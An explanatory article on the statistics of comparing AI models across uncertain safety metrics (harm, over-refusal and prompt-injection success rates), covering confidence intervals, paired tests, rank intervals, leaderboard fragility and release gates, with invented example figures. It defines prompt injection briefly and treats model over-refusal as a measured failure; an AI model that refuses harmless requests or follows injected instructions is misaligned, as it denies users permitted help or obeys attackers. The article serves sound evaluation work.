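# Choosing among AI systems when several safety metrics are all uncertain

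## The choice between models and the statistics it rests on

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems often have to choose among several language models, or decide whether a new model may replace the one in service. Much of their evidence comes from safety tests. In a typical test, an evaluator sends a model a few hundred prompts, and a judge (a person or another AI model) decides which responses count as failures. The share of failures is the model's score. Most evaluations produce several such scores, one for each kind of failure, and the model with the best score on one may not have the best score on another. Each score also depends on which prompts were used, so another few hundred prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and sometimes changed which model did best.

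Both difficulties appear in AI companies' own reports. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and it resisted the attacks in one outside benchmark better than any earlier Claude model. But it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a small drop in the election integrity score as within the margin of error. Reporting such margins is not yet routine. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical methods, finds that the tools exist but that evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

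### Three models and three metrics

Suppose a company runs an assistant on model A, the incumbent, and is considering two candidates, B and C. Its evaluators measure three rates. The harm rate is the long-run share of test prompts that lead a model to give a response the judge counts as harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of prompt injections that are judged to have made the model misbehave. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. All the numbers are invented, and lower is better in every row.

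| Metric | Test size | A (incumbent) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 400 prompts | 3.0% (12) | 2.0% (8) | 5.0% (20) |
| Over-refusal rate | 250 prompts | 10.0% (25) | 8.0% (20) | 4.0% (10) |
| Attack success rate (prompt injection) | 300 attempts | 10.0% (30) | 8.0% (24) | 9.0% (27) |

B looks better than A on every metric, and replacing A with B might be right, but B's lead on harm is only four responses out of 400. C refuses far fewer harmless requests than A or B but has the highest harm rate.

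### True rates and measured rates

The 3.0% in the table is a measured rate. The company cares about the true rate, which model A would show over an unlimited supply of prompts like these. The gap between the two is the sampling error. Nobody can observe it directly, but its typical size, the standard error, follows from the data. For a proportion p measured on n independent prompts,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

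The standard error of A's harm rate is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or 0.85 percentage points. It is 0.70 points for B and 1.09 points for C.

An evaluator usually turns the standard error into a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors either way. A's interval runs from 1.3% to 4.7%, and B's from 0.6% to 3.4%. If the evaluator drew new prompts again and again and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. (The recipe relies on a normal approximation, which fails in small samples.)

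The company has only 400 prompts, so the idea of an unlimited supply needs some defence. Most later work builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Miller assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, and that the evaluator wants the model's average over that population. Under these assumptions a test is an experiment, and the ordinary statistics of experiments apply to it. The assumption of random drawing is convenient, but test authors seldom choose their prompts that way. The interval therefore applies only to prompts of the same kind as those in the test, and users may send very different ones.

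An evaluator can also care only about the prompts in the test, rather than treating them as a sample from a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider interval is the relevant one for a company about to expose a model to new prompts.

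Even with the prompts fixed, a score moves from one run to the next, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller splits the variance of a score accordingly. One part comes from the choice of questions, the other from the model's varying answers to a given question:

Var(score) = ( variance between questions + average variance within a question ) / n.

Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides the variance from randomness in the answers by K, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new questions.

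None of these calculations account for errors in judging. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, added the variation that comes from the choice of AI judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The intervals in the example are therefore best read as minimum widths.

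### The difference between two models

A decision to replace A turns on differences between models. If the evaluators had tested A and B on separate sets of prompts, the two sampling errors would be independent and their variances would add:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ) = √( 0.85² + 0.70² ) ≈ 1.1 points.

B's lead over A on harm is 1.0 point, which is slightly smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.2 to +3.2 points, so the data are compatible with B being considerably safer than A or somewhat more harmful. The same calculation for the other metrics gives the following differences from A, where a negative number favours the candidate.

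| Difference from A, in points | B: difference (SE) | B: 95% interval | C: difference (SE) | C: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | −1.0 (1.1) | −3.2 to +1.2 | +2.0 (1.4) | −0.7 to +4.7 |
| Over-refusal rate | −2.0 (2.6) | −7.0 to +3.0 | −6.0 (2.3) | −10.4 to −1.6 |
| Attack success rate | −2.0 (2.3) | −6.6 to +2.6 | −1.0 (2.4) | −5.7 to +3.7 |

Of the six intervals, only the one for C's lower over-refusal rate excludes zero. None of B's leads over A can be distinguished from sampling error, even though B appears to win on every metric.

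The company would probably have sent the same prompts to every model, and then the sum above throws information away. Some prompts are hard for any model to handle safely, and most are easy for all of them. When A and B face the same hard prompts, a test with unusually many of them raises both scores and leaves the gap between them roughly where it was. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference on each prompt first and the average afterwards. Its variance, in Miller's notation with s for the score on one prompt, is

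Var(A − B) = ( Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B) ) / n.

The covariance is positive when two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and pairing then reduces the error without requiring more prompts. If their failures are uncorrelated, the covariance is about zero and pairing doesn't help. The covariance could also be negative, though Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models.

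How much the company gains depends on the overlap between A's 12 harmful responses and B's 8, which the table doesn't show. If no prompt drew a harmful response from both models, the standard error of the difference stays at 1.1 points. If five prompts drew harmful responses from both models, seven from only A and three from only B, the correlation is about 0.5 and the standard error falls to 0.8 points, but the interval still runs from −0.5 to +2.5. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, also finds no clear difference in this case. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and treats the other ten as coin tosses. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time.

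Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of pairing across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On a coding test of 164 questions, two models that each solve about half of them need a gap of 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. On the harm test that would be about 0.85 points, close to the figure for five shared failures. However, all of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and rare harmful responses may not overlap between models in the same way.

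Safety evaluators can run paired comparisons. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gave the same 600 prompts to six models and compared their responses prompt by prompt. xAI's Grok 4 had a higher rate of harmful responses than each of the other five, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Pairing can also change the conclusion drawn from a quick look at a score table. In Miller's hypothetical example, one model wins two of three tests by about 3 points each and loses the third by 2.5. Only the 2.5-point loss is statistically significant in the paired analysis, because that test has 5,000 questions, while one of the others has 164 and the other repeats 250 questions in several languages.

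### Prompts that come in families

The repeated questions in Miller's example raise a further problem, because every formula so far assumes that prompts are independent, and safety prompts often are not. Test authors write a template ("explain how to make X") and fill it in many ways, or paraphrase one request ten times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

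The standard correction is the design effect, which survey statisticians devised for samples of whole households or villages. With m prompts per family and a correlation ρ between outcomes within a family,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective sample size = n / design effect.

The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information as the related prompts in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety tests. Ten prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. If the company's 400 harm prompts were 40 families of ten with that correlation, the effective sample size would be about 210, and the standard error of A's harm rate would rise from 0.85 to 1.2 points.

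The correlation between questions from the same family varies widely across tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. With 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% confidence interval was no wider and contained the true score only 51% of the time. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule and the correlation is about 0.9. This reduces the effective sample size to around 130 questions and widens the margin from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. In Qiu's data, software repair tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.03. An evaluator therefore has to estimate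 ρ for each test. A test with very few families contains too little information to do this, so Qiu suggests borrowing the estimate from a pilot or from earlier models' results.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family, so a report should state whether its score counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that the judge found worse than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, and one of the four prompts drew a harmful response in about half of its samples. Readers can't work out from the published figures what share of all responses were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

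Clustering reduces the precision of a comparison less when every model answers every prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. For estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. For comparing models, differences between prompts largely cancel, so widening the error by the same design effect would adjust it in the wrong direction. Clustering still matters if the gap between two models varies from one family of prompts to another. If model B beats model A on one template and loses on another, the number of templates limits the precision of the comparison, and Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for that case.

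### Errors of decision

A statistical test can find a difference between models whose true rates are equal (a false positive), or miss a difference that exists. Evaluators conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive when the rates are equal. A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a stated size. If the true harm rates of A and B were 3% and 2%, a test with 400 separate prompts for each model would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% power would take about 3,800 prompts per model, or about 1,950 shared prompts if the paired correlation were 0.5. Failing to find a difference between A and B on 400 prompts is therefore weak evidence that they are equally safe.

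Testing several metrics raises the chance of a false positive. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a stated set of comparisons. If A and B were truly identical on all three metrics, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time.

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. On measured rates, B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other, because B has the lower harm rate and C has the lower over-refusal rate. Given the intervals above, B's true rates may not dominate A's.

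### Five ways to choose

There are five main views on what the company should do with its table. Some statisticians would rank the models and state how uncertain each rank is. On the harm rate, B's lead over C is larger than sampling error would explain, but A could rank first, second or third.

A regulator or a cautious developer might prefer a release gate, a rule fixed in advance that keeps A in service unless a candidate is shown to be no worse than A on any metric, within a stated tolerance. C would almost certainly fail on harm. Whether B passed would depend on the tolerance, because a system can score better than A in testing and still actually be worse.

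A Pareto comparison requires no tolerance and no exchange rate between metrics. If the measured rates are treated as exact, it eliminates A and keeps both B and C. Whoever has to live with the result then chooses between those two.

Minimising expected loss goes further and assigns a weight to each kind of failure. Compared with B, C has 4 points less over-refusal, 3 points more harm and 1 point more successful attacks. If a point of harm has more than one and a third times the weight of a point of over-refusal, B has the lower expected loss, whatever the weight on attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that uses a similar weighting. It averages refusal of harmful requests with compliance on harmless ones, and gives refusal the greater weight.

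People who want to fix the measurements first would not choose a model yet. They would want to know how many families the 400 prompts came from, whether a second judge would agree with the first, and whether the prompts resemble those the assistant will receive in deployment. They might well spend the next month's budget on new prompts before debating whether to choose A, B or C.

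## Ranking the models and stating how uncertain each rank is

The main argument for ranking is that the company can run only one model as its assistant, so it must eventually order A, B and C, or at least decide which comes first. Rankings are also easy to use. A buyer who reads that B came first on harm doesn't need to judge whether 2.0% is a high rate for this kind of test, and can compare B's places on two tests that use different scales. Defenders of rankings concede that a bare list misleads, because two models one response apart look the same as two models a hundred responses apart. They propose keeping the list and printing a rank interval beside each model, which is the range of positions it could truly hold given the sampling error.

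In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) argue that organisations use leaderboards to buy models and route queries, so noise in the rankings leads to poor purchases and needless switching. If a published ranking includes only the comparisons that the data support, a buyer can act on those and treat the rest as open.

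### Earlier work on uncertain ranks

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to pick the best of several populations, under the name "ranking and selection". One idea from that field is the indifference margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The analyst sets it in advance, and the procedure then only has to separate populations that differ by more. The company might decide, for instance, that a difference of half a point of harm is too small to matter.

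In machine learning, the standard method for comparing several classifiers on several data sets is the Friedman test, which Janez Demšar recommended in 2006. The analyst ranks the classifiers on each data set, averages each classifier's ranks, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the analyst then tests the classifiers in pairs, correcting for the number of tests. The Friedman test does not require a common scale across data sets and is robust to outliers (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015).

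One drawback is that the test counts each data set as a single observation, however many prompts it contains. If the company treated its three metrics as three data sets, the mean ranks would be 1.3 for B, 2.0 for C and 2.7 for A, and differences at least that large would arise by chance 36% of the time. With three models and three metrics, the result can be significant only if every metric ranks the models in the same order. Mean ranks also depend on which models are included, so adding a fourth can change the result of comparing two of the original three. AlphaGalileo's *Pairwise statistical comparisons of multiple algorithms*, a notice of research published in December 2025, reports that a team led by Min-Ling Zhang found that tests on mean ranks can give results that contradict common sense.

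More recent work starts from the scores themselves. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, observed that people always rank neighbourhoods and countries by estimates rather than true values, which can leave the ranks very uncertain, so they built confidence sets for the ranks. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, turned the method into software that gives a confidence set for one population's rank, for all the ranks at once, or for which populations are among the best few. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, point out that the software assumes normally distributed estimates and does not suit small samples, so an evaluator should be careful with it on a small safety test, such as one with eight harmful responses.

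### From pairwise differences to rank intervals

The construction takes three steps. The evaluator compares every pair of models and notes which differences are too large to put down to sampling error. For each model, the evaluator then counts the models shown to be better and the models shown to be worse. With M models and rank 1 as the best,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better,

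worst possible rank = M − number of models shown to be worse.

If the data don't establish which of any two models is better, the rank interval for each of the M models runs from 1 to M. Each comparison the data do establish removes the worst remaining rank from the better model's interval and the best remaining rank from the other model's.

A single false positive among the comparisons would make two intervals too narrow, so the evaluator has to control the family-wise error rate. Holm's procedure, a common choice, compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal) with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If that comparison passes, the procedure compares the next smallest p-value with a higher threshold, and it stops at the first failure. If the evaluator treats the three sets of responses as independent, the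 harm rates in the example give the following values.

| Pair | Difference in harm rate | Standard error | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 3.0 points | 1.3 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| A and C | 2.0 points | 1.4 | 0.15 | not reached |
| A and B | 1.0 point | 1.1 | 0.36 | not reached |

B's lead over C on harm would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only comparison, but it is not significant after correcting for all three, so the procedure stops there. A less conservative correction, based on the distribution of the largest of the three standardised differences, gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.053, which is also not significant. Every model's rank interval on harm is therefore 1 to 3. On over-refusal, C's lead over A is significant, with a p-value of 0.008.

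| Rank interval, corrected within each metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Over-refusal rate | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Attack success rate | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The harm result depends on the company wanting to make a statement about all three models together. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish marginal intervals, each of which has a 95% chance of containing its own model's rank, from simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all being right. A marginal interval for B needs only B's two comparisons, so the threshold rises to 0.025, B's lead over C becomes significant, and B's interval narrows to 1–2. This interval is valid if the company chose B before the test. If it chose B for having the lowest measured harm rate, the marginal guarantee no longer applies, and the lowest of several measured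 rates also tends to understate that model's true rate.

Two shortcuts give wrong rank intervals. Readers often check whether two models' score intervals overlap, but ranks depend on the differences between scores, so the interval for the difference is the one to check. On harm, B's interval of 0.6% to 3.4% overlaps C's interval of 2.9% to 7.1%, yet the difference between them has a p-value of 0.021. The second shortcut is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the test with replacement, ranks the models again, repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. A buyer especially needs a reliable interval when models are nearly tied, but in simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini where some models were truly tied, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from the counting method.

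Paired comparisons can narrow the rank intervals without new data. Suppose five of B's eight harmful responses came on prompts where C also gave one. Then only B would have responded harmfully on three prompts and only C on fifteen, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.008. B's interval would become 1–2 and C's 2–3, while A's would probably stay at 1–3.

### What the interval allows for

The width of an interval also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models in 57 subjects, with data on 15 models and 100 wordings of the prompt. They first treated each combination of subject, question and wording as an observation, which gave 570,000 observations and a clear order. When they instead averaged within subjects and used the 57 subjects as observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models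 could each have held fourth place. The order was clear again when they used the wordings as observations, even after they cut the wordings to 57 to match the number of subjects.

So the choice of subjects affected the ranking far more than the choice of wording did. The first, very precise ranking describes only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The company needs the wider interval if its 400 harm prompts cover only a handful of topics, such as weapons or fraud, and users will ask about others.

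*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* explicitly accounts for variation between tasks. The method gives each model a rank interval on each task, using the counting method above. It then takes a low quantile of the model's lower endpoints across tasks and a high quantile of its upper endpoints. These form a prediction interval for the model's rank on a new task of the same kind. Neuhof and Benjamini tried the method on TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 prediction models for tabular data on 51 data sets. The leaderboard's overall score placed one version of the nearest-neighbour method above five other models, but the rank intervals put every version at the bottom throughout. Two of the leading models had identical prediction intervals, although one's rank was well determined on some data sets and uncertain on others, while the other's was uncertain on almost all of them.

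In both of their applications, Neuhof and Benjamini chose settings that guarantee these prediction intervals only a 45% chance of covering a model's rank on a new task. A stronger guarantee requires more tasks. With the example's three metrics, 45% is the highest coverage the method can guarantee at the usual 5% error rate per task, and all three models would still get an interval of 1–3.

The method also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from one population, which the harm rate, the over-refusal rate and the attack success rate clearly are not. For several metrics, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend merging them into a composite score before ranking. Whoever designs the composite must then decide how much each metric should count, which is the hardest part of the company's problem.

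### Checking a leaderboard more than once

B's lead over C narrowly missed the threshold. At the same rates, about 430 prompts instead of 400 would be enough to pass it. The company might want to run a few more prompts, but adding prompts until the lead passes the threshold raises the error rate above 5%, because each new test is another chance of a false positive.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 test items and recomputed the rank intervals at 200 points along the way. Standard intervals, which are designed for a single check, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the pairwise test. With only one planned check, the same intervals were wrong in under 4% of runs.

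Their alternative, the rank confidence sequence, stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. To test the claim that B is safer than C, five imaginary gamblers start with one unit of money each. On every prompt, each gambler bets a fixed fraction of their money, from 3% to 50%, that B will do better than C. If B is in fact no safer, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gamblers' average wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole test, so the evaluator can stop at any time for any reason.

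In the example, if no prompt drew a harmful response from both models, the gamblers would win 20 bets on B, lose 8 and break even on the other 372 prompts. Their average wealth would end at 5.7 units. They would need 20 if B and C were the only models, and they need more with three.

Khosravi and Huo turn bets into ranks by first listing every possible ordering of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 orderings. Each ordering implies that certain bets should lose money, and the method rules out the ordering once the average wealth from those bets reaches 20. A model's possible ranks are the ones it holds in the remaining orderings. Listing every ordering becomes impractical beyond about eight models, so they give faster versions of the calculation for larger sets.

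One test of the method used the results of 395 language models on six benchmarks and took the order on the full benchmark as the truth. Among the twenty highest-scoring models, the method had settled the order of half the pairs halfway through MMLU and 99% by the end. ARC-Challenge was harder for the method, which had settled none of the pairs by the halfway point and 82% by the end.

Khosravi and Huo's method can also save money, because an evaluator may stop testing a model as soon as its position is clear. Deciding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Because of its added protection, the method settles fewer pairs early in a test than a single planned look with standard intervals. At the halfway point, it matched or beat the strongest standard procedure on five of the six benchmarks. The method requires the evaluator to run the items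 in random order and to fix the list of models in advance, so the company could not add a newly released model D midway.

Repeated looks also occur when an evaluator runs the same benchmark several times. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting method for that case, where the main source of noise is variation in the models' answers. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, 9 of 20 runs each gave a different ranking from the 20 runs combined. All the reversals involved the same three closely matched models. The method settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs. Its guarantee covers only the questions in the benchmark, and it fails if the runs are not independent, for example because a provider's cache returns stored answers.

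### Leaderboards built from votes

Much of the research on uncertain ranks concerns Arena, a public site long known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor submits a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that the site had by then collected more than 3.5 million votes and that the gaps between first and tenth place were often statistically insignificant. Votes record which answers people prefer, and a preferred answer can still be harmful. The rankings matter here because many buyers consult them and researchers can examine the individual votes.

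Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each language model i has a score θ_i, and the probability that a voter prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning a vote between them, and a model that leads by 0.2 has a 55% probability. The site picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they were never paired directly, because their results against common opponents link their scores.

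Neuhof and Benjamini applied the counting method to 45 models, each with more than 2,000 contests in a public release of about 140,000 votes. The interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained only first place. The next seven models all had intervals within places 2 to 8, so the data did not establish an order among most of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked twelfth, with an interval from 9 to 20. For about half of the models, the interval matched the range that Arena publishes, and for the rest it was wider.

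An overall rank may also be the wrong measure for a buyer with one use in mind. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score depend on features of the prompt, computed intervals for the differences between scores, and obtained rank intervals from these by counting. They compared ten models on the same public votes, using ten prompt tags such as code, mathematics and creative writing. For prompts tagged only as highly specific, xAI's Grok 4 ranked first, and its interval included no other rank. Qwen-Max ranked first for both code and mathematics, but its interval extended to fourth for code and seventh for mathematics.

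This is a good case for reporting uncertainty with rankings, since the method found a clear winner in one category but not in most others. The Grok result still calls for some caution, because the table contains a hundred marginal intervals, one for each of ten models in ten categories, and we would expect up to five of them to miss the true rank.

Arena also keeps collecting votes, so the problem of repeated looks applies here too. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces a betting method for this setting, where the site can also choose which two models to show next. The method directs votes to the pairs that are hardest to tell apart and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

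### How few votes can change the order

Another way to check a ranking is to count how many votes must be deleted to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the votes with the largest effects, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. They applied this method to several leaderboards and, for comparison, to basketball.

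| Contests | Deletions that change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In each, the second-placed version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats such a defeat as very improbable, so the defeat lowers the loser's score much more than an ordinary one would. The MT-bench ranking was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also covers only six models, which leaves larger gaps between their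 scores.

It is easy to read too much into these figures, because deleting the two most damaging votes out of 57,477 is very different from drawing a new sample of voters. First place changed so easily mainly because the top two models were almost level, and a rank interval would probably have shown them as tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, provide evidence for this. They extended the check to adding and reversing votes, across seven data sets. When they changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order on Chatbot Arena barely moved. When they required that the confidence intervals in the new order not overlap, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary below 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, this requirement raised the number of deletions needed from 2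 to 19.

Still, 19 votes are only 0.03% of the total, and someone who wants to promote a model can choose their votes carefully. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. A rank interval accounts for sampling error but not for planted votes.

The number of deletions needed to change first place depends on the search method. Huang and colleagues, in the earlier study, needed two on Chatbot Arena and 18 on Webdev Arena, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five and 179, respectively. Both searches are approximate, so the smaller number for each leaderboard is closer to the true minimum, which may be lower still.

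Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed whole models, as happens when a company retires one. Removing the most influential model from Chatbot Arena deleted 6.2% of the votes. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. A buyer comparing two models on such a leaderboard therefore relies partly on votes about other models.

The company can run the same check on its own test. If its evaluators dropped five prompts on which only A gave a harmful response, A would overtake B. Those five are 1.25% of the prompts, a larger share than it takes to change first place on most of the vote leaderboards, but B's lead is still well within sampling error.

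### Wide intervals and tiers

Even wide rank intervals can rule models out, which is the usual reply to a manager who receives three intervals of 1–3 and reasonably asks what the ranking was for. In the Arena data, a buyer who wants one of the best eight models can discard the other 37, though the order within the eight is mostly unsettled. Khosravi and Huo formalise this by sorting models into tiers. A model is in tier 1 if no other model is shown to be better, in tier 2 if some tier 1 model is shown to be better, in tier 3 if some tier 2 model is, and so on. With 95% confidence, every model in tier 3 truly ranks third or lower, and likewise for the other tiers.

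How much the tiers help depends on the candidates. Mogstad and colleagues allowed for uncertainty and found that the countries at the top and bottom in reading, mathematics and science stayed there fairly reliably. Their ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by social mobility was also quite precise, but became much less informative when they included every zone. Halfway through MMLU, Khosravi and Huo's method had settled 91% of the pairs among twenty models spread across the leaderboard, but only 50% among the top twenty.

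Unfortunately for the buyer, a shortlist usually looks like the second group. By the time a company is down to three candidates it has already discarded the clearly worse ones, and the tiers have done most of their work. In the example, all three models share tier 1 on harm and on attack success. On over-refusal, B and C are in tier 1 and A is in tier 2, because C is shown to be better than A. (B is not, which is why a difference in tier should not be read as a proven difference between any two models.)

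The data don't establish an order on harm, so the company could choose on price or pay for more prompts. If safety is its main concern, it would be a mistake to install B just because B shares a tier with A. The data don't show B to be worse than A, but B's rank interval of 1–3 means it could be the most harmful of the three.

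## Releasing only a model shown to be no worse on any metric

If a company won't install B while B could still be the most harmful of the three, it can use a release gate. The gate puts the burden of proof on B by keeping A in service unless B passes on all three metrics.

Supporters of this kind of release gate hold that a developer should not trade one safety requirement against another. C's refusal rate on harmless requests is 6 points lower than A's, and a weighted score could treat that as compensation for a harmful-response rate that is 2 points higher. But the people hurt by the extra harmful responses are mostly not the people who benefit from fewer refusals. A requirement may also come from a law or a contract, in which case the company has no authority to trade it away. Averages make such trades hard to see. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise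 Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, begin with the case of an updated model whose average score rises while its performance drops on one "slice" of the evaluation, such as a language, a task or a group of customers. Their statistical methods apply equally to slices of one metric and to separate metrics.

European AI policy already contains a rule of this form. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), lets a developer skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on every relevant benchmark. High scores on these benchmarks indicate dangerous capabilities. The developer must also add a safety margin for measurement error. The code is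 voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and this condition governs exemptions rather than release. The code also doesn't spell out how to treat scores with margins of error that are far from negligible, like those in the example.

### Three readings of "no worse"

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse. Let D be the candidate's measured rate minus the incumbent's, so a positive D means the candidate did worse, and let ε be the tolerance.

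- Point estimate: release if D ≤ ε.
- No harm detected: release if D − 1.645 × SE ≤ ε.
- Non-inferiority: release if D + 1.645 × SE ≤ ε.

The factor is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only one direction of error matters for each rule, and a margin of 1.645 standard errors on that side leaves a 5% chance of error. Under the no-harm rule, the company blocks a candidate only if it is past the tolerance even on a favourable reading of the data, whereas under a non-inferiority test the company passes a candidate only if it is within the tolerance even on an unfavourable reading.

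Suppose the company tolerates an increase of 1.5 points in the harm rate and 3 points in each of the other two metrics. The brackets below show the lower and upper bounds that the two statistical rules use.

| Difference from A, in points | Tolerance | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1.5 | −1.0 (−2.8 to +0.8) | +2.0 (−0.3 to +4.3) |
| Over-refusal rate | 3 | −2.0 (−6.2 to +2.2) | −6.0 (−9.7 to −2.3) |
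| Attack success rate | 3 | −2.0 (−5.8 to +1.8) | −1.0 (−4.9 to +2.9) |

B passes under all three rules, although the data don't show it to be better than A on any metric. Four hundred prompts are too few to establish that B is safer than A, but they are enough to show that B is unlikely to be more than 1.5 points more harmful.

C passes on over-refusal and, barely, on attacks. Its harm rate is 2.0 points worse than A's, which is already past the tolerance, and the upper bound is +4.3, so C clearly fails the non-inferiority test. But the lower bound of −0.3 is well inside the tolerance, so a company that releases whenever it has detected no harm would release C.

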